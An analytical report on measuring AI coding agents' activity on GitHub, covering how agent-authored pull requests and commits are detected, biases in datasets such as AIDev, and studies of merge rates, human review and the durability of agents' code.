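Comparisons within the 2026 review are more reliable than those between reviews, because GitHub recalculated its push counts for earlier years using the same definitions and a twelve-month window. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* that programmers pushed code more often in one year than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion, a factor of 2.7. Contributions to public projects reached 2.5 billion, 2.2 times the 1.12 billion in the 2025 review.

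Merges are the easiest series to follow from one review to the next. Rojas gives 402 million for two years earlier, and GitHub's 2025 review gives 402.7 million for the same year, so the definition doesn't seem to have changed. If it hasn't, merges rose 29% in one year, to 518.7 million, and then 2.5-fold, to 1.3 billion. The reporting periods are 13 months apart because GitHub moved the start of its reporting year from September to October, but this makes little difference to increases of that size.

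The merge series probably also covers private repositories, although the 2025 review places the 518.7 million merges in public ones. GitHub counts both pushes and newly opened pull requests as contributions. The review reports 986 million pushes and an average of 47.5 million new pull requests a month, or 570 million for the year. Their total of nearly 1.6 billion exceeds the 1.12 billion public contributions, so at least one of the two counts must include private work. The later figures suggest that the pull request count does.

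By September 2026, according to 新智元, monthly merges had grown nearly fourfold, pushes 4.9-fold and commits more than fivefold. Merges, the closest of the three to finished work, grew the least.

One reason is that agents commit (save their work) after almost every step, whereas a person usually commits after finishing a piece of code, according to GitHub's engineers. The same bug fix can produce more commits when an agent makes it. New repositories with an agent configuration file, which gives a coding agent its instructions, averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub calls this a correlation, and people who set up such a file are probably more serious about their project to begin with, but frequent saving is likely part of the gap too.

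Programmers on the forum Hacker News argued about the commit count in August 2026. One said it was inflated, since GitHub has to handle pushes, however many commits they contain. Another replied that a push with a hundred commits uses more resources than a push with one. Both points are fair, but they concern how many servers GitHub needs, not how much software people are getting. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, made a similar distinction at the launch of the 2026 review: "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters."

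GitHub's 2025 review contains an early sign that discussion doesn't grow with the number of proposed changes. New pull requests rose about 20%, while comments on pull requests and issues (bug reports and feature requests) were flat and comments on commits fell 27%. If comments were split between pull requests and issues as before, each pull request received about a sixth fewer on average. Changes may have been smaller and needed less discussion, or reviewers may have had less time for each. GitHub described all such figures as observations, not evidence of cause.

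### Pull requests without a detected agent

The agents' share in the 2026 review also gives an estimate of how many pull requests everybody else opened. If the agents' 17 million pull requests were 17% of the total in March 2026, the total was 100 million, and 83 million had no detected agent. In September, agents opened 110 million. GitHub puts their share at more than 40%, so the total was below 275 million and the remainder below 165 million. The estimate depends a good deal on the exact share, so the table also shows the result for a share of 45%.

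| Pull requests | March 2026 | September 2026, if agents' share was 40% | September 2026, if it was 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by a detected agent | 17 million | 110 million | 110 million |
| All | 100 million | 275 million | 244 million |
| No detected agent | 83 million | 165 million | 134 million |

The March total of 100 million new pull requests is consistent with GitHub's other numbers. The 2025 review reported 43.2 million merges a month for 47.5 million new pull requests, a ratio of 91%. At that ratio, 100 million new pull requests would mean 91 million merges, close to Fedorov's spring peak of 90 million.

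Pull requests with no detected agent therefore grew by 60% to 100% in six months. They had already grown from fewer than 47.5 million a month in the 2025 review to 83 million in March. If their number had stayed at 83 million until September, agents' share would have been 57%, which GitHub would hardly have described as "more than 40%".

New users can't account for much of the increase. GitHub's membership grows 25% a year, so six months of growth would add about 12%, or 10 million pull requests, to the March figure. The actual increase was between 51 million and 82 million. Older kinds of automation are also too small to explain it. Dependabot, a GitHub program that proposes updates to outdated components, opened 40 million pull requests in all of 2025, or 3.3 million a month.

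People may have opened more pull requests because AI tools made them faster, or because they split their work into smaller pieces. GitHub's Cassidy Williams noted the second habit in GitHub's 2025 article on the year's code pushes, writing that pull requests were becoming shorter and more focused. But habits would have to change remarkably to double the total number of pull requests in half a year.

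Undetected agents probably explain much of the difference. GitHub describes its figure as a floor because it includes only pull requests first drafted by an agent that GitHub could detect. If people working without agents still opened 47.5 million pull requests a month, the average in the 2025 review, agents would have been behind about half of all pull requests in March and four-fifths in September. Those shares are likely too high, since they attribute all growth to agents, but they show how much the detected share could understate agents' activity.

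The figure is a minimum for agents' involvement, not for how much of the final code they wrote. GitHub counts a pull request as agent-started even if a person rewrote most of the draft before merging it. Rojas also reported that about 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others. Agents' share of pull requests can therefore be higher or lower than their share of the code.

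The September figures also suggest that merges weren't keeping up with new pull requests. If there were between 43 million and 50 million merges in September 2025, nearly four times as many a year later would be roughly 170 million to 200 million. That is equal to about 60% to 80% of the 244 million to 275 million new pull requests, down from 91% in the 2025 review. Some of the drop may be due to delay, because a pull request opened late in September might not be merged until October, and this matters more when the numbers are rising quickly. The rest would be pull requests that maintainers had refused or left unanswered.

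## How pull requests by agents are identified and counted

Neither a commit nor a pull request has a field that records whether a person or a program wrote the code. Git stores whatever name and email address the programmer's computer supplies. People counting agents' work therefore have to look for traces left by the tools, and their totals depend on which traces they choose. Microsoft hasn't explained which traces it used, but several outside groups have explained their choices, and their explanations show how large the errors can be.

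### Five kinds of trace

The most reliable trace is the account that opened the pull request. GitHub Copilot's coding agent, Google's Jules and Cognition's Devin each use their own account. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, checked samples of such matches by hand and found no errors. But the method misses any agent that works under a person's name. In a collection of more than 180 million public repositories, they found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own email address. Adding text signatures raised the total to 850,157, so the address alone had found 3.3% of them.

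Counting by account also credits the agent with some human work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had added commits of their own to 38% of the merged Copilot pull requests in which nobody had asked the agent for changes.

A second trace is the branch name, which Codex starts with "codex/" and Cursor, an AI code editor, starts with "cursor/". Searching for these prefixes can find pull requests that an agent submitted under its user's account, but it misses those from users who have changed the prefix in the settings. It also picks up pull requests from people who type the prefix themselves or continue an agent's branch by hand. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), branch names produce more false matches than accounts or commit markers do.

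Programmers can credit a second author by adding a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message, and Claude Code adds one for Claude by default. According to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code users can replace its line with any text, and Cursor lets users and administrators turn its own line off. The line can also disappear when a maintainer squashes a pull request's commits into one.

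The co-author line can also be false. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, added Copilot as co-author to commits it had not helped with, even for users who had disabled the AI features. The setting that adds the line was off by default in March 2026, but a change on 16 April turned it on for all commits.

Some agents also sign the description of the pull request, for example with a note that Claude Code generated it. Descriptions that programmers write themselves lack such a note. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that people can copy or quote a signature, so a simple text search may match a pull request that only discusses a signature. An agent may also write the description for code that a person wrote.

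The last trace is an agent configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but not which changes the agent made, if any. Khosravani and Mockus found that 63.6% of projects with Claude's files also had commits with traces of Claude. The other projects may have used Claude without leaving signatures in their commits, or stopped after setting it up. These files are also easy to hide. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) that a fifth of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the shared repository.

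### Ten pull requests, three agent shares

The table below shows ten pull requests that a project might receive in a month. The last three columns show how many a researcher would attribute to agents by checking only accounts, then also branch names, and then also co-author lines.

| Pull requests | Who wrote the code | Visible trace | Accounts | Accounts and branches | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
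| 1 | Copilot's agent | Its own account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Codex, under a user's account | Branch name | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | Claude Code, on a user's computer | Co-author line | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | Claude Code, with the co-author line turned off | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | A person whose editor wrongly credits Copilot | Co-author line | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | People | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agents' share** | **60%** | | **10%** | **30%** | **60%** |

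The broadest method misses the sixth pull request and wrongly includes the seventh, so it gets the right share only because the two errors happen to cancel out. If the repository also contains a CLAUDE.md file, a survey of projects would count it as using agents, regardless of what share of its pull requests came from agents.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset from Queen's University in Canada. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by running a separate GitHub search for each of five agents, as they describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025).

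| Agent | What the search looked for | Start date | Pull requests by 22 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch prefix "codex/" | 16 May 2025 | 411,621 |
| Devin | Devin's account | 24 December 2024 | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch prefix "copilot/" and Copilot's user name | 1 January 2025 | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch prefix "cursor/" | 1 January 2025 | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 1,509 |

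The first version of the AIDev dataset had 456,535 pull requests, 90% of them from Codex, across 61,453 repositories. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) report in *AIDev* that by 1 August 2025 it had grown to 932,791 pull requests across 116,211 repositories. Sohail and colleagues used a later release, with 2.7 million pull requests up to November 2025, and Horikawa and colleagues used one that runs to the end of March 2026.

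The AIDev dataset can't show what share of all pull requests come from agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports that the version with 932,791 agent pull requests has only 6,618 human ones, a small sample for comparison, so the agents' 99% share of that version reflects how the dataset was put together.

Some of the "human" pull requests also involved AI. At least 5% of them include a statement that an agent helped, according to *AgenTag* (2026). *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a check of 200 pull requests that AIDev had not flagged. Of these, 5.5% showed evidence that an AI tool had written the code or the description (margin of error 2.8% to 8.9%). Neither figure includes AI help that left no trace.

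AIDev also gives a skewed picture of which agents people use. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with their own count of commits and found nearly opposite results. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but 843 commits in their count, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They explain that Codex works in the cloud and submits pull requests, which maintainers often squash, while Claude Code commits directly and signs its work. Over the same period, AIDev missed 79% of the repositories in which they found commits by Claude Code.

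The dataset is still useful for checking Microsoft's figures because it covers May 2025, the month Microsoft starts from. Codex came out on 16 May, and GitHub released a public preview of Copilot's coding agent on 19 May, so the 83,000 pull requests Microsoft counted for that month include only about two weeks of activity from two of the three products it names.

AIDev contains 411,621 Codex pull requests from 16 May to 22 June. Even if all 83,000 agent pull requests in Microsoft's May count came from Codex, that leaves nearly 329,000 for the first 22 days of June. Microsoft counted 2.3 million in March 2026. If the two counts use similar definitions, agents' pull requests at least quadrupled within weeks of the launches and then grew no more than sevenfold in the next nine months.

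Counting only merged pull requests would raise the limit slightly, from seven to a little over eight, based on the merge rate of about 87% that Robbes and colleagues cite for Codex. Microsoft may also have detected fewer of Codex's pull requests than AIDev did. In either case, the 28-fold figure is a poor measure of how fast agents' activity grew once the products were established.

### Agents' share of public pull requests

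To calculate agents' share of pull requests, researchers need to count all pull requests in a fixed set of projects. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) does this for a million open-source repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, including the programming platform Node.js. AI World looked for pull requests with an agent as co-author. The share of these pull requests rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, and their number grew sixfold between September and March.

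Pull requests by people also rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 in a few months, then fell for two months after March. The decline may be partly seasonal, because code production dips every April, according to AI World.

The 10% figure is probably too low. Codex doesn't sign its commits, according to Amplifying, a research group that tracks coding agents, so a search for co-authors would miss most of its work. The sample is also mostly established projects, which have been slower to adopt agents than new ones.

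Amplifying's own figures cover all of public GitHub. It samples the most recent pull requests and checks each for traces of an agent. The November edition of *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reported such traces in 21% of 1,805 pull requests, and Claude Code alone accounted for 19.4%. The December edition reported them in 17.8% of 1,990, with Claude Code at 16.9%.

Random sampling error is about plus or minus two percentage points, but the timing of the samples may matter more. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counted 207,000 pull requests on 31 October that carried Claude's mark, or 19.8% of the public total. That implies about a million public pull requests a day, so a sample of 1,805 covers less than three minutes of activity. The time of day, or one person running many agents at that moment, could shift the result.

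Amplifying's figure for all of October is higher, at 30.1% of pull requests in repositories written mainly in one of 32 programming languages. The language restriction may explain part of the gap, but the samples also seem to miss some agents. In late October, the other five leading agents together had about 30% as many weekly pull requests as Claude Code. At that ratio, Claude Code's 19.4% would imply a total of about 25%, not 21%. The 30.1% is also imprecise, because counts that rely on agents' signatures can vary by 30% to 40% from one measurement to the next, according to Amplifying's methodology page.

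| Agent | Weekly pull requests, late October 2026 | Late November 2026 | Main trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.6 million | 1.9 million | Signature |
| Codex | 318,000 | 286,000 | Data linking the work to a cloud task |
| Cursor | 119,000 | 107,000 | Signature |
| Jules | 23,134 | 9 | Own account |
| Copilot's agent | 12,025 | 170 | Own account |
| Devin | 10,623 | 14,774 | Own account |

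Jules and Copilot's agent nearly disappeared from Amplifying's counts within four weeks, more likely because GitHub or the companies changed something that Amplifying's searches rely on than because people stopped using them. Amplifying calls both counts exact and attributes Copilot's decline to falling use, but two products from different companies are unlikely to have lost almost all their users in the same month. In November 2025, one of the signals Amplifying used to identify Codex stopped working, and the agent seemed to vanish until Amplifying found a replacement.

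GitHub's own share for September 2026, more than 40%, is higher than any of these estimates. It generally includes private repositories, where companies may use agents more, and GitHub may see traces that outsiders can't. The outside estimates therefore neither contradict nor confirm GitHub's share.

### Agents' share of projects and commits

Academic researchers have more often studied how many projects use agents. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for agent configuration files and commits signed by agents. By 21 February 2026, between 22.2% and 28.7% of the projects had adopted agents. The lower figure includes only projects with a visible trace of agent use.

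The upper figure adds an estimate of projects whose use of agents went undetected. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), a later study by the same researchers, shows the method most clearly. Of the projects with agent files, 73.2% also had commits with traces of an agent. The researchers assumed that commits would reveal the same proportion of agent users among projects without such files. Commits had revealed 1,510 agent users in that group, so they estimated the group's true total at 1,510 ÷ 0.732, or about 2,060.

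That study covered 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, and estimated that 72% to 76% of them used agents as of April 2026, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and a new project is more likely to reach that size in a few months if an agent does much of the work.

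Agents' share of commits is much smaller than their share of projects. Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by conventional bots. They included only projects with at least one commit by an agent, so the share across all projects would be lower. Horikawa and colleagues found a share of about 6% from June 2025 to August 2026 in 1,226 active projects that were at least five years old. They left out Codex because their method couldn't identify its commits.

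### Real growth and changes in labeling

The table compares growth in these counts with the figures from Microsoft and GitHub. The doubling times assume steady growth.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agents' pull requests | May 2025 to March 2026 | 28 times | 2.1 months |
| GitHub | Agents' pull requests | September 2025 to March 2026 | 4 times | 2.9 months |
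| AI World | Agents' pull requests in critical projects | September 2025 to March 2026 | 6 times | 2.3 months |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Agents' share of commits in projects that use them | December 2025 to March 2026 | 4 times | 1.5 months |
| Robbes and colleagues | Share of older projects that use agents | October 2025 to April 2026 | 1.7 times | 7 months |

The first four all show agents' visible activity doubling every few months or faster. AI World's sixfold increase supports GitHub's fourfold one especially well, because it comes from an independent count over the same six months. The share of projects, which was between 15% and 19% in October 2025, grew much more slowly. This is compatible with the other counts, because each project is counted only once, like each person in Microsoft's user share.

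But all five depend on the traces that agents leave, and the companies that make the agents keep changing those traces. According to Amplifying, Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then about a million a month through the spring. A chart of those signatures would suggest a sudden surge in Cursor's use, although programmers had already been using it heavily.

A change in how an agent works can have the same effect. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code's normal workflow didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025, although it was already making large numbers of commits. Amplifying counted 7,700 pull requests a week with Claude's mark in September 2025, 18,800 in December and 1.6 million in late October 2026. Some of this increase may be work that Claude would previously have committed without a pull request. The new workflow began partway through Microsoft's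 ten months, so it could have raised Microsoft's count as well. The false Copilot lines in VS Code came after March 2026, too late to affect Microsoft's count, but they may have inflated later counts based on co-authors.

Counts that rely on labels can also miss growth in agent use. In the new projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median commit with no trace of an agent added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. They consider it implausible that people had suddenly started writing so much more code per commit, and suspect that agents made many of these commits without leaving a trace.

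Researchers could avoid the problem if they could recognize an agent's work from its content. Horikawa and colleagues tried this by removing the signatures from millions of commits and training software to tell agents' commits from people's. The best clue was the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. But when agents' commits made up about 6% of the total, their actual share, at most a third of the commits the software flagged had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned work by agents, but the researchers couldn't tell how many.

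## What happens to agents' pull requests after they are opened

Once researchers have linked a pull request to an agent, they can check whether anyone merged it, who looked at it first and whether someone later had to fix the code. Many studies use the same subset of the AIDev dataset, the 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). That is less than 4% of the agent pull requests in AIDev. Popular projects usually have maintainers and users who care what goes into the code, so the results may not apply to a hobby project run by one person.

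### How many get merged

The share of pull requests that are merged varies widely by agent. In the table, the figures for popular projects cover all 33,596 pull requests and come from *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). The last column uses counts from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), which followed 9,428 pull requests in 489 popular Python projects up to 20 November 2025.

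| Agent | Merged, popular projects | Median time until merged or closed | Merged, Python projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 2 hours | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours | 37.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours | 69.4% |

Copilot's agent ranks last in one sample and third in the other. One reason may be that Watanabe and colleagues calculated merge rates from all pull requests opened, including 2,312 still undecided when the data ended, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only those merged or closed. Copilot's agent had been in public preview for only ten weeks by the end of July 2025, so an unusually large share of its pull requests may still have been open.

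Neither set of rates is a ranking of the agents by quality. Half of Codex's pull requests were merged or closed within about a minute, which is too fast for anyone to read much code. Users had probably often decided to keep Codex's work before they opened the pull request. If users discard an agent's bad attempts before opening a pull request, its merge rate will be higher than that of an equally good agent that opens a pull request before starting work.

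Merge rates also depend on the task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted pull requests by topic and found that maintainers generally merged a higher share of those with a narrow, well-defined purpose than of those that required understanding the wider project. An agent that people trust only with routine jobs can therefore have a higher merge rate than a programmer who takes on difficult ones.

### Agents and people in the same projects

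The largest comparison with human work covers infrastructure code, the files that specify which servers, networks and permissions a cloud service should set up. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 repositories, dated January 2025 to May 2026. They first removed about a third of the pull requests that seemed to come from people, because conventional bots had opened them. They also searched pull requests from ordinary accounts for commits with traces of undisclosed agents.

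Maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests involving undisclosed agents and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, however, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for pull requests involving undisclosed agents. The difference can reverse when agents do most of their work in projects that merge nearly everything, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Project | People's pull requests merged | Agents' pull requests merged |
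|---|---|---|
| Run by one owner | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Run by a team | 56 of 80 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Both together | 75 of 100 (75%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

Agents' pull requests are merged less often than people's within each project but more often overall. To account for this, Barrak and colleagues used a regression with a separate baseline merge rate for each repository, and controlled for the size of the change, the month and the infrastructure tool.

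For pull requests openly labeled as an agent's, the gap was 8.4 points even for the same type of change in the same repository. The type matters because agents get different work. Of these pull requests, 34.0% created new infrastructure, compared with 21.4% of people's. Maintainers may be harsher on work labeled as an agent's, or developers may check the code more carefully before submitting it under their own names, and the figures fit both explanations.

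*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research on Claude Code that compared pull requests made with and without the agent by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers again merged a smaller share of those made with the agent. So the high raw merge rates seem to depend a good deal on where people use agents.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision, even after controlling for the change, the agent and the project's popularity, language, size and age. In 280 projects with pull requests from both agents and people, waits varied more between projects for agents than for people. A project one standard deviation slower than average multiplied the typical wait by about 2.8 for agents and 2.2 for people, at least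 for waits of several hours. Refusals followed the same pattern.

Russo also corrected for unequal observation time. AIDev's records of agents' pull requests stop on 30 July 2025, but he collected the outcomes of the human ones in June 2026, which gave maintainers up to eleven more months to deal with them. The extra time could have made people's work look more successful, so he treated every human pull request resolved after 30 July 2025 as still open. This changed the status of 8.1% of the human pull requests.

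### Who looks at the code first

Of the 33,596 agents' pull requests covered in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 84% had no record of human review. That includes 20,621 (61.4%) with no recorded review by anyone, human or machine, and another 7,625 reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (15.9%). *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites this paper but mistakenly gives 61.4% as the share with no record of human review.

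These figures miss reviews that left no written record, such as when a maintainer reads the code and merges it without commenting. Duma and colleagues also seem to have left out formal reviews and comments on particular lines, because their total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the number of general discussion comments that Watanabe and colleagues found in the dataset. This probably made little difference to the share counted as reviewed. Russo included formal reviews and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, compared with 38.6% for Duma and colleagues.

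The 84% looks less alarming when compared with human work from the same projects. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But the form of participation differed. People worked without AI reviewers in 25.2% of the reviews of human pull requests and 8.1% of the reviews of agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human work, so counting comments would overstate how much people evaluated the agents' code.

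Many agent pull requests are merged too quickly for a review. According to Russo, 57.7% of the merged ones took six minutes or less to merge, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, maintainers or automated rules merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without any comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

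The person who starts the agent can often merge its work. Project owners or members launched 43.8% of the agents' pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. Russo couldn't identify who launched a fifth of the agents' pull requests, mostly Devin's, so the 43.8% figure may be too low. But the launcher's role accounted for at most about a tenth of the differences between projects, so owners merging their own agents' work is only part of the explanation.

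Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), all from projects with at least 500 stars. In 288 of them (79.1%), they found no sign that anyone had asked for changes or edited the code. The agent revised its work after feedback in 28 cases, and a reviewer added commits in another 28. Such changes were made to 29 of the 49 pull requests from Copilot's agent and 1 of the 167 from Codex. This fits the idea that users had often settled on Codex's changes before opening the pull request.

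Human review of agents' pull requests seems to have become more common since then. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full pull request histories of projects in another public dataset. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the share for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. Duma and colleagues found a much higher share for human pull requests, with 69% having no visible human participation. The two studies must count review differently or cover very different projects, so the trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

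The trend also depends on what counts as a review. 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests got no more independent a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who starts an agent counts as a reviewer of its work or as an author checking his own.

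Reviews by bots don't appear to fully replace reviews by people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 pull requests, reports that maintainers merged 45.2% of those that only AI reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. People may choose to review the more promising changes, though, in which case their reviews didn't cause the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that when people review AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code.

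### Why maintainers refuse them

A refused pull request is not necessarily a bad one. Peralta and colleagues also read 353 refused pull requests, with two people classifying each.

| Reason for refusal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or code that didn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a change overtaken by another or inactivity | 110 | 31.2% |
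| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Agents' failures seem to cause between 35.7% and 68.8% of refusals of their pull requests. The lower figure assumes that none of the unexplained refusals were due to the agent's failure, and the higher figure assumes that all of them were. Among refusals with a visible reason, the share was 53.4%. Peralta and colleagues conclude that refusals greatly overstate agents' errors, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues repeat the 35.7% figure in support of the same point, but that figure is the lowest possible share.

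The large unexplained group may come from how Peralta and colleagues chose their sample. They describe the pull requests as human-reviewed, but they seem to have removed only those with comments solely from bots and kept those with no comments at all. For example, they kept all 2,834 merged Codex pull requests, although people rarely comment on Codex's work.

The reasons for refusal also differ by agent. Clear failures accounted for 47.8% of refused Codex pull requests but only 24.2% of Devin's, where workflow reasons were the most common. Maintainers refused a larger share of Devin's pull requests overall, so its lower share of clear failures doesn't mean it is the more reliable agent.

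*Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes two other studies that show how the choice of sample affects the reasons found for refusal. Ehsani and colleagues classified refused pull requests by hand and found that most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. Hindi and colleagues looked only at refused pull requests with review comments and found mostly functional failures, where the code didn't do what it should. Reviewers have more to write about when code is broken, so a sample that requires comments will contain more broken code.

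Whether a pull request was rejected for a bug or as a duplicate is important for judging an agent's ability, but matters much less for measuring output. If two agents fix the same leap-year error and the maintainer merges one fix, the other may be flawless but doesn't improve the software.

### How large the changes are

Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests are bigger or smaller than people's. Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones and concluded that agents made smaller changes to fewer files. Barrak and colleagues found that agents' infrastructure changes were about four times as large as people's. In the projects that Russo compared, the median pull request changed three files for both agents and people, though agents changed somewhat more lines.

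Differences in projects and tasks, and the choice between typical and average values, probably explain much of this. Ogenrwot and Businge describe human pull requests as often having more commits, but their totals average 18.3 commits per agent pull request and 4.6 per human one. Both can be true if most agents' pull requests are small and a few contain a very large number of commits.

Maintainers also merged larger changes less often in the research that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes, and Destefanis and colleagues found this for every agent they studied. An agent could therefore raise both its merge rate and its number of pull requests by splitting one large change into several small ones.

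### Which merged changes need fixing

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for mistakes in merged pull requests. For each one, they searched for a later pull request in the same project that came within 30 days, was labeled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. Many such matches are coincidences because some files change often, so two of the researchers judged a sample by hand and a language model judged the rest. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had identified and agreed with 54.

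The search found a possible fix for 20.9% of agents' merged pull requests and 14.7% of people's. After the check, these figures fell to 3.68% and 2.34%. To avoid mixing projects, the researchers compared the two groups within each of 218 projects and then combined the results. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The absolute difference is small, about 13 extra fixes per thousand merged pull requests.

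The agents in this comparison were also very early. Every pull request needed 30 days of follow-up before 28 June 2025, so the comparison includes only those merged by about the end of May, when Codex had been available for two weeks.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code for longer, in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were newer on average than humans', so they had less time to be changed, and a simple count of changed lines would be misleading. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare patients who joined a trial at different times, compares lines of the same age. At each age, it measures what proportion of the lines still unchanged are changed next. The hazard ratio is the ratio between the two groups' rates, and 1 means no difference.

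Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how long agents' and people's code survived when they compared lines of the same age within the same project and allowed for the type of file. The hazard ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.45. Before these adjustments, agents' code seemed to last longer, with 75.8% of its lines unchanged at the end of the study, compared with 65.6% of people's.

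The study did find that agents' lines were corrected, mainly to fix bugs, at a 49% higher rate than people's. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' commits also introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line of source code as people's, according to an automated scanner. The rate at which agents' lines changed for any reason, not only corrections, varied widely between projects. Relative to the rate for people's lines, it was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. Review may prevent problems, but projects that review more pull requests probably differ in other ways too.

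Other studies found little or no difference in quality.

| Study | Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | Share of later changes that corrected defects | 25% to 26% | 23% |
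| Barrak and colleagues | Pull requests that introduced wasteful or hard-to-maintain settings | 10.4% | 10.3% |

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests from each group. They found that agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

For their figures, Barrak and colleagues paired each agent's pull request with the human one closest to it in time in the same project, preferably of similar size. The median gap within a pair was seven days. This controls for the project and the period, but two changes of similar size in the same week can still be very different tasks.

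### Why the follow-up studies disagree

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tests how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. It reuses the data of an earlier study by the same group, *Will It Survive?* (2026), which covers 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. The researchers analyzed these lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked lines that moved and whether they gave equal weight to each line or to each pull request.

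Agents' code lasted longer than people's in 24 of the 44 analyses that combined Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. There was no difference in 19, and agents' code changed sooner in one. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any given age. Code can last because it works or because nobody uses it, so lasting longer doesn't necessarily mean it is better.

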